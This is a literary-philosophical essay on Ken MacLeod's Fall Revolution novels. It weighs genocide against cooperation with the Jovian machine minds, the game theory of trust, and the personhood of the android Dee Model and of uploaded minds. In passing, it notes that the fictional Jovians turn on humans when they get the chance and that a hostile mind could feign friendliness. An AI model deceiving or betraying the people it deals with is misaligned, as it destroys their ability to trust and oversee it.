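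Ellen May goes further and treats the danger as a certainty. Farrell reports that she thinks artificial minds cannot be conscious and must be enemies of organic life. He attributes her attitude partly to xenophobia and partly to two centuries of bitter experience, and Danny Reviews likewise traces her hostility to her personal history. Her certainty is the weakest part of the argument, because she has shot down every probe for two hundred years and so has had little chance to meet a friendly Jovian.

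Her claim that nobody can verify the Jovians' aims is much stronger. Glenn (2020), in *Best 1998 Adventures (8)*, describes a force planning a pre-emptive strike on a foe whose goals and worldview it cannot understand. The Division watched Wilde and Meg at close range for five years and still could not determine their loyalties. The Jovians' speed makes the problem worse, because even an accurate report on what they want would be about 19 years out of date, by their reckoning, within a week.

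This ignorance undermines her confidence that the interests will clash, because if humans cannot tell what the Jovians want, they cannot know that it is harmful. Her argument is stronger if she claims only that the interests may clash and that humans might not survive finding out. Critics should answer this version, which does not depend on prejudice against the Jovians.

The Jovians think faster than humans and show signs of having begun to evolve again, which supports the claim that their power will grow. But the first fast folk collapsed for unexplained reasons, which shows that growth in such minds can reverse. Ellen May could reply that nobody should risk the human race on the hope that such an accident will happen again.

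She also believes the chance to destroy them will pass. Jupiter's gravity makes their destruction credible for now, because it holds the Jovians down and speeds up anything that falls on them. Publishers Weekly mentions comets used as superweapons in the fighting later in the book, and the planet is an unusually good target for them. Anything falling from far away arrives at about 60 kilometres a second, and at that speed each kilogram carries over 400 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. In July 1994, four years before the novel came out, fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. The Division can't learn from this how deep its targets live or how many would survive. Once the Jovians can leave the planet, though, a comet will no longer reach them all.

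An attack might make an enemy of a harmless population, since any survivors would have good reason to fight back. Suppose that *p* is the chance that humanity perishes if it waits, and *q* the chance that it perishes if it strikes, perhaps because the strike fails and the survivors retaliate. If only human lives count, humans should strike whenever *p* is greater than *q*. The Solar Union has about 30 billion people, so if *p* is one percentage point higher than *q*, striking saves 300 million lives on average.

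The calculation changes if the Jovians' lives count too. Let *N* be the number of humans, *J* the number of Jovians, and *w* the weight that a Jovian life has compared with a human one. Leaving aside Jovians who escape the attack, a strike then saves more than it destroys only if

(*p* − *q*) × *N* > *w* × *J*

If each Jovian counted as much as each human and there were a tenth as many Jovians as humans, the strike would have to cut the risk to humanity by more than ten percentage points to be justified. If there were as many Jovians as humans, it could not be justified even if waiting meant certain death for humanity and striking meant certain safety. The Division has no count of the Jovians, but Ellen May doesn't need one because she defines good as good for us, which sets *w* at zero.

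Most of the case therefore depends on who "us" includes. Ellen May shouts the definition at Mary-Lou Smith after running out of other arguments. Smith, drawing on the same philosophy, replies that "us" includes anyone it is possible to work with. Shalizi thinks Ellen May's argument is much the weaker, except on one major point. If she really can destroy the fast folk, there will be no power left to join or fear, and the true knowledge gives her no reason to hold back.

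### The charge of genocide

Many readers call this plan genocide. Kara.Reviews finds Ellen May "uncomfortably genocide-happy" and her devotion to the true knowledge creepy. The 1948 Genocide Convention covers acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. It does not mention posthumans, but Ellen May's plan has the same structure because she wants to kill all the Jovians for being Jovians, including those who have never harmed anyone.

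Guillermo, a Goodreads reader, remembered from a college course that societies preparing for genocide begin by dehumanising their victims. He saw the same process in the novel's debate over whether posthumans are living beings with a place in the universe or just sentient viruses. He also pointed to the passage where Ellen May accepts that she is evil from the Jovians' point of view and enjoys the thought: "I hug my human wickedness in a shiver of delight." He asked his readers to imagine such reasoning in Germany in the 1930s or Rwanda in the 1990s. He still loved her as a character, and it frightened him to find that he might have sided with her.

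Ellen May has three possible answers. She can deny that the Jovians are persons, as she does, but this works only if she is right about machine consciousness. She can say that evil is only a matter of whose interests suffer. Or she can plead self-defence, which is most likely to persuade someone who doesn't share her philosophy.

Self-defence normally requires an imminent threat that nothing milder will stop. The quarantine is milder and has worked for two hundred years, so she has to show that it is about to fail. Her best evidence is the activity on Jupiter and the stored minds on New Mars. But the stored minds only give her a reason to secure New Mars, since the Jovians are not responsible for what the colonists keep in storage.

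The Jovians' short lives also complicate the case for destroying them. If those lives feel about as long as human ones, a month spent preparing an attack would feel like some 80 years to them. Any who had made a threat would be gone before the bombs fell, and most of those killed would not have existed when the Division gave the order. Ellen May could say that a threat from a lineage is still a threat, but people have used that argument to justify killing children.

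Ellen May's appeal to interests has a different fault. Matt points out that if people can choose whom they count as "us", they can draw the circle as narrowly as they like. He imagines a last stage of the true knowledge in which machines supply every need and one person kills everybody else to be safe. At present, rough equality of power protects humans from each other, but on her principles, anyone who gained a decisive advantage would have the same reason to use it as she has to bomb Jupiter.

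She may still be right about the danger. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, wrote that he did not know whether she was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both. She would be both if the Jovians would have destroyed humanity and killing them was still the largest crime anyone had committed. Shalizi also wrote that the book made him want to join the Cassini Division when he grew up.

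Ellen May's side wants to bomb the Jovians, and the other side wants to try talking to them. Danny Reviews reports that she loses the debate.

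## The case for cooperating with the Jovians

Mary-Lou Smith's side wins the debate without giving up any of Ellen May's principles. Smith agrees that the universe has no moral law and that people should follow their interests. She thinks anyone who takes this seriously should try to work with the Jovians.

Smith asks why anyone should expect stronger and cleverer beings to be worse than humans, and suggests they might be better. Ellen May retorts that good means good for us. Smith replies, in a passage Shalizi quotes, that humans, posthumans and non-humans are all "machines with minds in a mindless universe" and have reason to work together if they can. Smith regards other beings as "them" rather than "us" only when working together is impossible.

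Her suggestion that the Jovians might be better is weak, since the first fast folk were brilliant and still kept slaves. But she only needs the more modest point that intent can't be inferred from power. The true knowledge even gives a reason to want strong partners. On Shalizi's account, a self-interested creature should look for allies with the most power and the interests closest to its own. He says anyone who passes up a useful alliance is stupid rather than wicked, because they stay weaker than they need to be.

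There may even be a precedent for cooperation. Sullivan argues that a socialist fast mind, friendly to humans, created and ran the Solar Union, the society Ellen May is defending. He admits that *The Cassini Division* contains only a tiny hint of this, and that readers have to connect it with *The Star Fraction* and *The Sky Road*.

### Caution and hatred

Smith also explains why the Division's officers read the same doctrine so differently. In a speech that Farrell quotes, she tells them that two centuries of conflict have let their personal dislikes "rankle into hatred". They have dwelt for even longer on the harshest parts of the true knowledge. By making struggle so much more important than cooperation, she says, they have turned a truth into a lie.

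Her charge gives the Solar Council a reason to discount the officers' judgement, though it proves nothing about the Jovians, because people who hate an enemy may still be right about it. Farrell describes the Division as a small military elite that selects its own members, and an officer who came to doubt the war would probably not have stayed for two hundred years.

The true knowledge tells its followers both to join forces with anyone whose interests match their own and to defeat anyone whose interests clash. Farrell points out that the names "Union" and "Division" are a pun on these two ways of reading the doctrine, with the Union emphasising the first instruction and the Division the second. Shalizi reaches a diagnosis close to Smith's through the sociologist Raymond Boudon, who thought that successful ideologies lend themselves to exaggeration, in which believers forget the conditions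 attached to an idea. Shalizi says the whole plot arguably comes from Ellen May exaggerating one part of the true knowledge in this way.

### How patient the bandits must be

MacLeod had already read about the game theory behind Smith's position. He says that *The Stone Canal* touches on *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

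Shalizi's bandits each take $1,000 from a raid if they cooperate, while one who betrays the other takes $2,000 and leaves the victim $500 worse off. If one betrayal ends their cooperation for good, whether they should cooperate depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next round compared with the present one. A bandit with a δ of 0.9 values $1,000 from the next raid as much as $900 today.

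If both cooperate on every raid, each can expect

1,000 + 1,000δ + 1,000δ² + … = 1,000/(1 − δ)

A bandit who betrays takes $2,000 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays when

1,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,000

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. Shalizi does not work out this threshold, but it follows from his figures. At exactly 0.5, all the later raids together are worth $1,000 today, the same as the extra money from cheating. At 0.9 they are worth $9,000, and only a fool would cheat.

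Neel Krishnaswami, commenting on Shalizi's essay, warns that results like this are extremely sensitive to the rules, and that by varying the set-up people can use this game to argue for pretty much anything. If the bandits know that their tenth raid will be the last, each will cheat on it, since nothing comes after. They then have no reason to cooperate on the ninth either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. If any raid might be the last, δ has to include the chance that there will be another. A bandit whose δ would otherwise be 0.9, but who sees only an even chance of another raid, has an effective δ of 0.45 and should cheat. Minds that live as fast as the Jovians may well have a δ below the threshold.

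Ending cooperation for good is also a very harsh punishment. If humans responded this way to the viruses that crashed their computers, they could never deal with Jupiter again. Smith could reply that the Jovians of 2303 are new players, since the minds that sent the viruses are long gone. She could also ask for a more forgiving rule. Two tit-for-tat players who both start by betraying each other will do so forever and earn nothing, unless one of them risks $500 by cooperating first. Shalizi notes that more forgiving players can invade a population that plays tit-for-tat.

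Milder punishment, however, would deter the Jovians from cheating only if they were more patient. Against tit-for-tat, a bandit can cheat once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to cooperating. This earns 2,000 − 500δ over the two rounds, compared with 1,000 + 1,000δ for honest play, so honest play does at least as well only if δ is at least two-thirds.

### The power to hurt

Humans and Jovians meet Shalizi's condition that each side must be able to punish the other for cheating, but only while the Jovians stay inside Jupiter. The humans have forts and comets, and the Jovians have viruses. Smith's peace therefore depends on the Division's weapons. She has to persuade Ellen May not to use the comets, but would be unwise to ask her to give them up. Farrell concludes that any utopia will have its own Cassini Division.

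In the novel's passage about infants, they have power over adults because adults value them, which suggests another possible source of security. A commenter on MacLeod's reply, posting as weareastrangemonkey, likewise argues that our own interests can include the welfare of other people, even if they can never return the favour. If the Jovians cared about humans in this way, peace could last after humans lost the ability to fight, but Smith has no evidence that they do.

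Both sides also need something to gain. Humans would get back radio, electronics and most of the solar system's resources. The Jovians' gain is less clear, apart from an end to the bombardment. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, suggested that they were sane descendants of the mad originals and might need metals or fusion power, which humans could sell them.

Humans might fare badly even in a successful partnership. Shalizi observes that partners always fight over how to divide what they gain together, and that the stronger one has the advantage. The Jovians could keep every agreement and still take nearly everything. At the extreme, humans could belong to Smith's "us" as servants.

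Shalizi nevertheless sides with Smith, unless Ellen May really can destroy the fast folk. She would have to be able to destroy all of them, because any survivors would certainly be enemies.

In the same online discussion as Sullivan's 2005 comments, Peter Tillman asked how likely hostile posthumans were to leave themselves open to such a crude attack. Sullivan thought it not very likely in general, though he saw the Jovians as an odd case. He also wondered whether even a swarm of comets was enough for a planet as big as Jupiter, and whether any survivors would announce themselves. Ellen May might therefore bomb Jupiter and still not know whether the attack had worked.

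Even if an attack were certain to succeed, killing the Jovians would deprive humans of whatever they could have offered, as well as removing the danger. By her own principles, Ellen May should strike only if the safety is worth more to humans than the partnership. She would say that survival is worth more than any amount of trade, which is reasonable if survival really is at stake.

### What the two of them disagree about

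In the speeches that Shalizi and Farrell quote, Smith argues from self-interest, not from mercy or the Jovians' right to live. Ellen May shares this ethics but disagrees with Smith about the facts. She thinks the two species' interests must clash, while Smith thinks they may coincide. According to Sullivan, Ellen May would suspect even peaceful Jovians, because they are more capable than humans and nobody could tell whether they were honest or hiding a plan to turn on humans.

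The disagreement over who counts as "us" looks more like one about values. Ellen May includes only humans. For Smith, the answer depends on whether cooperation is possible, which is a question of fact. Smith's reading is closer to the doctrine, which does not say that allies must be human.

MacLeod sided with Ellen May in a 2000 *Locus* interview, *Morality, Mortality, Mentality*, saying "Ellen's belief is mine." He argued that nothing is good apart from what is good for humans. He said that morality is sympathy and that sympathy needs shared emotional capacities, so humans have no obligations to non-human beings of any kind. But he added that people may deal with aliens entirely pragmatically. Smith is proposing this kind of arrangement, a treaty that people can benefit from even if they owe the Jovians nothing.

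Smith's case does not require the Jovians to be conscious, because a partner that reliably returns cooperation is worth having either way. Shalizi says the arguments from evolutionary game theory apply to any sort of organism. Smith does speak of the Jovians as minds, though Ellen May denies that they have any.

### Whether "if we can" gives a test

Smith says that minds should work together "if we can", but the obvious way to find out whether they can is to try. Bandits can afford to try because a mistake costs them $500, but humans at Jupiter need some way to judge whether cooperation will work before they take the risk.

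The bandits' figures at least show how much confidence they would need. Let *p* be the chance that the other side will cooperate for as long as humans do, and suppose that otherwise it will betray them at once. Opening with cooperation is better than opening with betrayal if

*p* × [1,000/(1 − δ) − 2,000] ≥ (1 − *p*) × 500

| Discount factor δ | Value of lasting cooperation | Chance of good faith needed |
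|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,000 | 100% |
| 0.6 | $2,500 | 50% |
| 0.8 | $5,000 | about 14% |
| 0.9 | $10,000 | about 6% |

A patient bandit should therefore take a chance on a stranger who will probably cheat, but only because the loss is small. If betrayal cost $800,000 instead of $500, a bandit with a δ of 0.9 would need to be 99 per cent sure of the other's good faith. Ellen May thinks betrayal by the Jovians would destroy the human race. Salon's *A Trotskyist libertarian cyberpunk?* (1999) describes her as happy to wipe out every trace of Jovian life if there is even a chance that it threatens real humans. No test could satisfy her by that standard, because no test gives certainty.

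Anyone less absolute has to ask what evidence would raise *p*. Conversation would raise it little, because a hostile mind cleverer than its listeners would choose the same friendly words as an honest one. Molloy thought that the ability to persuade humans to welcome them would make the fast folk much more dangerous.

The Jovians' actions are better evidence. Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, reports that when humans finally talk to the Jovians, the Jovians seem reasonable. The humans ask them to stop the viruses and to explain how to get through the wormhole to New Mars, and the Jovians do both. Both favours are valuable, and humans can verify them.

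The Jovians' favours are strong evidence of good faith only if hostile Jovians would probably have refused them. If humans start out thinking good faith as likely as bad, and friendly Jovians would agree 95 per cent of the time and hostile ones 90 per cent, then agreement raises the chance of good faith only from 50 to 51 per cent. If hostile ones would agree just 10 per cent of the time, it rises to about 90 per cent. Stopping the viruses seems to be weak evidence, because the Jovians could start them again. They cannot take back an explanation of the wormhole, but hostile Jovians might also want traffic to move through it. A better test would be to ask the Jovians to give up something that only hostile ones would badly miss, such as their means of attack.

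RichardM, another commenter on Shalizi's essay, suggests another reading of "if we can". He says the Solar Union knows how to work only with humans and beings like them, because it can predict when they will feel affection, regret, guilt or fear. He contrasts it with the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where people live alongside machine minds far superior to their own. On this reading, cooperation is a skill the Union has not learned. But as Sullivan points out, the Culture's humans designed their machines to get along with them, and nobody designed the Jovians to do so.

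The Jovians would have just as much trouble applying Smith's test to humans, who have been shooting down their probes for two hundred years.

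## Whether machines and copied minds are persons or property

Smith and Ellen May argue about what humans stand to gain or lose from the Jovians, but neither says much about what humans might owe them. MacLeod had already raised that question on a smaller scale in *The Stone Canal*, where a machine in the shape of a woman leaves the man who owns her and her new friends go to court to stop him from getting her back.

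### Dee Model's case

Dee Model's owner is David Reid, who is probably the wealthiest person on New Mars, according to Olson. In Glasgow in the 1970s, he dated Annette, who later married Jon Wilde. After Annette died, Reid had a copy of her body grown and put an artificial intelligence in it to create Dee, whom he "basically used as a sex toy", according to the page *Ken MacLeod*.

Reviewers differ about how Dee gets away from Reid. Glenn says she becomes self-aware and flees. According to Kirkus Reviews, she is liberated by Jay-Dub, the robot that houses the uploaded Wilde and has just grown a new human Wilde. Both accounts could be true if Jay-Dub gave her the means to escape and she did the rest, but the difference would matter legally. Dee is a runaway if she chose to leave, whereas Reid could claim she was stolen if Jay-Dub, his old enemy, tampered with her.

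In Allbery's account, Dee hides in a bar in Ship City, where she meets Tamara, an abolitionist. Then the new Wilde, who remembers dying on Earth and nothing since, walks in and sees that Dee has his wife's face. Tamara takes Dee out the back and escapes with her by boat down the canal. The abolitionists protect Dee and give her legal help to argue for her freedom. Neither Allbery nor Kirkus reveals the verdict. Kirkus says the escape sets off a wider struggle between people who want freedom for all intelligent machines and people who like things as Reid has them.

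New Mars has no state, so there is no public court to hear the case. MacLeod says he took Ship City's institutions from the American libertarians David Friedman, Murray Rothbard and Robert Nozick, and Farrell describes the result as radical libertarianism with binding arbitration. Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) explains how such a system might work. People pay private firms to protect them, and the firms agree in advance which arbitrator will settle disputes between their customers. Friedman expected such law to favour freedom, because most people will pay more to be left alone than others will pay to control them.

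That reasoning fails for Dee. She can't pay to be left alone, because anything she earned would belong to Reid, so her safety depends on strangers willing to pay for it. Arbitration also needs two parties who agree to accept the result. If Reid accepts Dee as one of them, he concedes part of his case, because property can't be a party to arbitration. His safer course would be to ignore her and bring a claim against the abolitionists for holding his goods.

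### What Reid can say, and what the abolitionists can answer

Reid has a better case than his conduct suggests. Dee would not exist without his money, and he took nothing from any living person to make her. He can argue that her wish for freedom proves little, because software can produce any sentence, and an enemy of his may have had access to hers. If judges free every machine that asks, anyone with a grudge can ruin a competitor by loading a few lines of code into his robots. He can also point out that the colonists fled from the fast folk and have good reason to keep thinking machines under tight control.

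Hachette calls Dee "information that wants to be free", borrowing a 1980s hacker slogan about software and data. Reid would agree that she is information, but he would claim to hold the only legitimate copy.

The abolitionists can reply that making somebody does not mean owning them, since parents do not own their children. Jay-Dub, a robot, tells the new Wilde that he made him, so under Reid's rule Jay-Dub would own Wilde. To act on her wish to leave, Dee hid, judged which stranger to trust and asked for help with a lawsuit. Reid can offer no better evidence that he has a mind himself. The possibility that her wish came from tampering is a reason to examine it, perhaps by lodging her somewhere neutral to see whether it lasts, but not a reason to send her back first.

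Reid's appeal to history also undermines his position. Olson says that Reid and Wilde both found themselves in robot bodies at Jupiter, labouring for the first AIs. Kirkus describes Reid as giving the orders there, so he may have been a foreman, but his brain was still a computer. His masters treated minds in machines as equipment, and he now treats Dee the same way. His best answer is that he was human first and Dee never was. The abolitionists therefore have to argue that personhood depends on a mind's abilities rather than its ancestry.

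The abolitionists also need only a fair chance that Dee has a mind, not certainty, because wrongly returning her would do more harm than wrongly freeing her. If a judge freed a mindless machine, Reid would lose an expensive possession and could be compensated, whereas returning a person would send a woman back to a man who will go on raping her.

This argument is hard to limit, however. Olson describes a city far too big for its people, who leave most of it to a wild ecology of robots until they need the space. Hunters go into those districts for spare parts. If some of these robots have minds, the hunters are killing people for parts. Olson also mentions a group of self-aware robots who have developed a religion. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a robot only carries out its owner's wishes, since probably no owner told them to develop one.

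A judge might free Dee without deciding what she is. Scotland's highest civil court did something similar in 1778 for Joseph Knight, whom John Wedderburn had bought in Jamaica and brought home to Perthshire as a servant. The judges held that ownership of this kind was unjust and that Scots law would not support it, whatever Jamaican law allowed. An arbitrator in Ship City could likewise refuse to enforce Reid's title to Dee, though Reid could look for another arbitrator.

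### Why self-owners need to know what a self is

On New Mars nobody legislates, and in the theories MacLeod borrowed, nearly every right is a property right, beginning with people's ownership of themselves. Dee therefore either owns herself or is property, and if she is property, Reid may do as he likes with her. A country with a parliament can compromise, as it does when its cruelty laws protect a dog even from an owner who is free to sell it.

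Rothbard's *For a New Liberty* (1973), one of the books MacLeod names, argues for self-ownership by ruling out the alternatives. Either each person owns himself, some people own others, or everyone owns a share of everyone. Rothbard rejects the second option because the owners would be treating other humans as subhuman. This is a sound argument against human slavery, but it doesn't show that Dee owns herself, because whether she counts as human is what is in dispute.

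Rothbard's later book *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) offers more support for Dee's case. He repeats the joke that we will recognise the rights of animals when they petition for them, and sees some truth in it, because he thinks rights belong to beings who can reason and make claims. He grants that rational Martians would probably have them. He also says that children come to own themselves fully when they show that they can, by running away from home. Dee has both run away and petitioned, so she literally meets his tests, although he had flesh-and-blood beings in mind.

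Dee's case also raises the question of who owns a cloned body, which Greg Beatty put to his fellow libertarians in Strange Horizons. Classical liberals would say it belongs to the person whose genes it carries, since people own their bodies, but also to whoever fed and raised it, since people own what they mix their labour with. Beatty says the theory then breaks down "into a Zen-like state of confusion". For Dee, the person whose genes the body carries is dead, Reid paid for the labour, and Dee herself, who lives in the body, is a third claimant.

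The confusion goes back at least to John Locke, whose *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) is the source of the labour theory. Locke held both that people own themselves and that they own what they make. These claims conflict because parents make children. Locke resolved the conflict by arguing that God is the real maker, since parents don't know how to design a child. His argument protects children from being owned, but it doesn't protect Dee, whose designers knew how to design her. Beatty points out that the novels he examined keep Locke's idea of the individual but leave out God, which makes even the protection for children look weak.

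Most of the Prometheus Award winners covered in his essay disappointed him. He complains that their heroes may explore and remake the whole universe so long as nobody tampers with "the essential human self". *The Stone Canal* is one of his exceptions, because MacLeod works out what copying and artificial minds would do to people before asking what freedom would look like. Grossberg, in the award's own series of appreciations, also says that independent robots with individual rights are of special interest to libertarians.

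Anders Monsen (1997), reviewing the book for the society's newsletter, *Prometheus*, called it a libertarian novel and not merely one with libertarian elements. He cited Wilde's political biography and the society on New Mars as evidence but did not mention Dee. Yet her case tests the colony's libertarianism harder than anything in Wilde's biography, because the colonists would lose a good deal by freeing her and lose nothing by freeing Wilde. TC, however, reviewing the novel for SFBook in 1999, thought that most of it was about what makes an intelligence and when it deserves freedom.

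Even a victory for Dee might not end slavery on New Mars. A reader named Matt, commenting on MacLeod's reply, mocked the assurance that a libertarian utopia won't become a slave state as long as nobody is debased enough to make slave contracts. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, while Rothbard thought nobody could sell his own will. If the colony's arbitrators followed Nozick, another owner in Reid's position could have his android designed to sign a slave contract.

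### One Wilde, several bodies

Dee has Annette's body without Annette's mind. Other characters combine body and mind differently.

| | Body | Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Dee Model | Clone of Annette | Artificial |
| Jay-Dub | Robot | Wilde's, with memories of his life, his death and everything since |
| The new Wilde | Clone of Wilde | Wilde's, with memories up to his death |
| A colonist who has died and returned | Clone | Copy from the latest backup |

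The last row comes from Publishers Weekly, which explains that anyone on New Mars with a clone waiting and a recent brain backup can be brought back from the dead. This undercuts any colonist's claim that a copied mind is only data, because some of the neighbours are copied minds and the speaker may be one too. The colonists have to believe that a person can survive as a recording, so they can't reject Dee just because her mind is software, though they can still object that it was never copied from anyone else's.

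Locke called "person" a forensic term, a word for deciding who deserves praise and blame. He thought that you are the same person as whoever you remember being. By that test, Jay-Dub and the new Wilde are both the man who died in Kazakhstan. But then they must also be the same person as each other, and they plainly aren't, because Jay-Dub worked as a slave at Jupiter and the new Wilde has never heard of it.

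Thomas Reid, a professor at Glasgow, made the classic objection to Locke in 1785. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be a brave officer who remembers the flogging, and then becomes an old general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. Locke has to say that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but that the general is not the boy. MacLeod's character Reid also goes to Glasgow, two centuries later, though MacLeod may or may not have had the philosopher in mind.

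A court does not need a theory of identity if it treats everything before the copying as common to both Wildes and everything afterwards as separate. Each has his own right to life and liberty. They share one estate, since otherwise people could double their money by copying themselves, and a creditor may collect an old debt from either but only once. The same rule settles their disputes with David Reid. Both can accuse him of the killing, which both remember, but only Jay-Dub has a claim for the years of forced labour. Only Jay-Dub is guilty of theft if helping Dee to escape was theft.

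Guilt is harder to divide between copies than money. The new Wilde remembers being accused of losing the Third World War, and Glenn thinks Wilde "may not have been entirely blameless". If he did wrong, both copies remember doing it. Punishing both would mean punishing one act twice, and punishing only one would mean choosing between two men with identical pasts.

Backups make it harder to decide who is responsible for a crime. Suppose a colonist records his mind on Monday, murders someone on Tuesday and dies on Wednesday. The man who steps out of the clone tank has no memory of the murder. By Locke's test he didn't do it, so any killer could escape justice by dying before making a new backup. If the court convicts him anyway, it punishes a man whose mind never intended the murder. Damages for murder are also hard to set in a place where death is, according to Hachette, "only a minor inconvenience"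 and the victim may be in court to dispute the amount.

The page *Ken MacLeod* says that MacLeod leaves such conclusions to the reader. The question seems likely to stay unsettled on New Mars, which has competing arbitrators and no supreme court.

### Ellen May's denial

According to the page *Ken MacLeod*, Ellen May believes that a recorded mind is no longer the same person and is not even human. She doubts that the posthumans are sentient and regards them as "just simulations".

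Ellen May does not distinguish between being a different person from the original, not being human, and not being sentient. An identical twin is not the same person as you but is still a person. Rational Martians would not be human, but they might have plenty to say. So the new Wilde could be somebody even if, as she thinks, he is not the man who died. Only the doubt about sentience bears on whether he, Dee or a Jovian can suffer.

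It is odd that she needs to doubt that the Jovians are conscious. The true knowledge gives nobody rights except what they can win or bargain for, so on her reading of it she could kill conscious Jovians without guilt. Yet she keeps insisting that they are not conscious. Farrell calls the Division's officers rationalisers, who give selfish reasons for unselfish acts. Perhaps she is doing the opposite, and has more conscience than her philosophy allows.

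Her view has a respectable counterpart in philosophy. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. The rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, by shape alone, and the rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer also shuffles symbols by rule, so running a program cannot be enough to produce understanding. The standard objection, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics think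 there would then be two minds in his head, and that the man would know about only one of them.

The Chinese Room fits Dee better than it fits Wilde, because the rulebook reproduces a speaker's conversation, whereas an upload reproduces the workings of a brain. Searle also argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no reason to expect more from a simulation of a brain. But a simulated sum is still a sum, as on a pocket calculator. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and the Chinese Room can't settle that question.

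MacLeod says he put a "half-formed hint" into *The Star Fraction* that Searle's argument might be deeply linked to an old worry of his about socialism, the argument of Mises and Friedrich Hayek that socialist planning is impossible. The idea probably came from the picture of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in Adam Curtis's BBC series *Pandora's Box*. In that picture, clerks in a room received papers, processed them by fixed rules and sent other papers out. The clerks did not have to understand what they were doing, and nothing guaranteed that the figures had any connection with the real world. MacLeod says he is not qualified to judge whether there is anything in the comparison.

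The comparison between Searle's Chinese Room and Mises's argument against central planning has some merit, since both concern symbols that have lost their connection to what they stand for. But Searle's room gives perfect answers, while Mises expected planners to give bad ones. If Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had worked as well as the room, the shops would have been full, and shoppers would not have cared whether it understood the goods it was planning.

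Hayek is also an uncomfortable ally for Searle, because he argued that prices let an economy use knowledge that no single person in it has. This comes close to the systems reply, with traders in place of the man in the room. Anyone who accepts Hayek's account of markets ought to be suspicious of the inference that nothing in the room understands because the man doesn't.

If socialism and thinking machines were either both possible or both impossible, neither society in the later books could be quite right about itself. Ellen May believes in socialism but not in thinking machines, and New Mars has thinking machines without socialism. In *The Star Fraction*, one name for the machine mind at large in the network is the Black Plan, so MacLeod may have been toying with the idea that both were possible and might even arrive as one thing.

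The novels contradict Ellen May's denial that machines and copied minds are conscious. Farrell counts her denial among the dubious assumptions that come with the true knowledge, and calls it unfortunate. Sullivan traces the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to *The Cassini Division* and says the nerds were right, since they got their Rapture and were conscious, "not zombie programs".

The narration of *The Stone Canal* is better evidence than either critic's opinion. MacLeod writes one of the novel's two strands in the first person, and Wilde still says "I" after his death, when he is a mind in a robot. A novelist decides which characters have an inner life, and MacLeod gave the uploaded Wilde one. Outside fiction, a first-person account wouldn't prove that an upload had an inner life, because a good enough Chinese Room could write one too.

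The evidence is thinner for the Jovians, whom readers meet through Ellen May's narration. Sullivan considers them as conscious as the originals, and Peter Tillman, replying to him, calls them "conscious and lively". They behave like minds, but the novel never shows the world from inside one of them, as *The Stone Canal* does for Wilde.

### The companion who stays

Wilde's own history is awkward for the abolitionists, because Meg, the sex slave he received at Jupiter, is still with him two centuries later. The plot reminds Allbery of a Heinlein novel, because the hero seems to get the same benefit from a loyal companion as he got from a slave. Reid does wrong by having a woman made to order, but the story rewards Wilde with the devotion of a woman he received without ordering her.

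Wilde is in a better position than Reid in some ways. He never owned Meg, and he was a slave of the same masters. She has stayed with him for two hundred years, and nobody has forced her to since the escape. But a mind built to please will go on wanting to please, so her loyalty looks the same whether she chose it or her makers did. Douglas Adams joked about this problem in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), where an animal bred to want to be eaten recommends its own shoulder to diners, and its enthusiasm makes the one who objects more uncomfortable.

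Owning Dee would be wrong however Wilde behaved, but Meg's example shows that the case against it cannot rest on Dee's wish to leave. If only minds that wanted freedom were entitled to it, a manufacturer could protect its customers' ownership by building minds that never wanted it. The abolitionists need a principle that also covers contented minds, perhaps that nobody may design a mind to need an owner. They would then have to restrict what engineers build as well as shelter runaways, and that would be hard to enforce because they have done away with the state.

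Meg weakens the novel more than the argument. Beatty complains that in other Prometheus winners, men who are able to reshape the women they desire make them younger and prettier. One of his examples is an artificial mind that slims down the virtual body of the scientist who created it. He doesn't make this complaint about *The Stone Canal*, but he could have. Allbery found the women the most interesting people in the book and noted that, apart from Dee, they seldom get much attention. MacLeod writes much less about Meg, who stays, than about Dee, who leaves, even though Meg is the harder case.

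### Rights and safety

Dee threatens only Reid's property, while the Jovians may be able to kill everyone. The novels don't support concluding from Dee that machine minds deserve trust, or from the Jovians that they deserve nothing. Farrell finds Ellen May's theory of consciousness dubious but thinks she is right to distrust the Jovians, who turn on humans as soon as they get the chance.

Being right about the danger would not excuse everything she does about it. A commenter on Farrell's essay, posting as mds, wonders whether the Solar Union would have held her to account or let the matter drop because events had proved her right, "albeit for philosophically dubious reasons". He adds that nobody should want her anywhere near first contact with another alien civilisation.

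The anarcho-capitalist Rothbard did not separate the question of whether a being has rights from the question of whether it is a threat. After granting rights to rational Martians, he supposed that they might be like vampires, able to live only on human blood. However intelligent they were, he wrote, they would be our deadly enemies, and we could not regard them as having the rights of humans. He added that they need not be wicked, since their needs alone would make them enemies. Ellen May, who opposes anarcho-capitalism, argues in much the same way about the Jovians.

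Ordinary law does better by separating the question of whether something has rights from the question of whether it may be confined. Doctors may confine a man with a deadly infection even though he keeps all his rights, but they must show that he is dangerous, use the mildest means that will work and release him when the danger has passed. Engineers may do whatever is necessary to stop a leaking reactor, since it has no rights. Somebody who believes the Jovians are conscious can therefore support the quarantine, but must then explain why it is necessary to bombard them with comets when forts have been enough to contain them.

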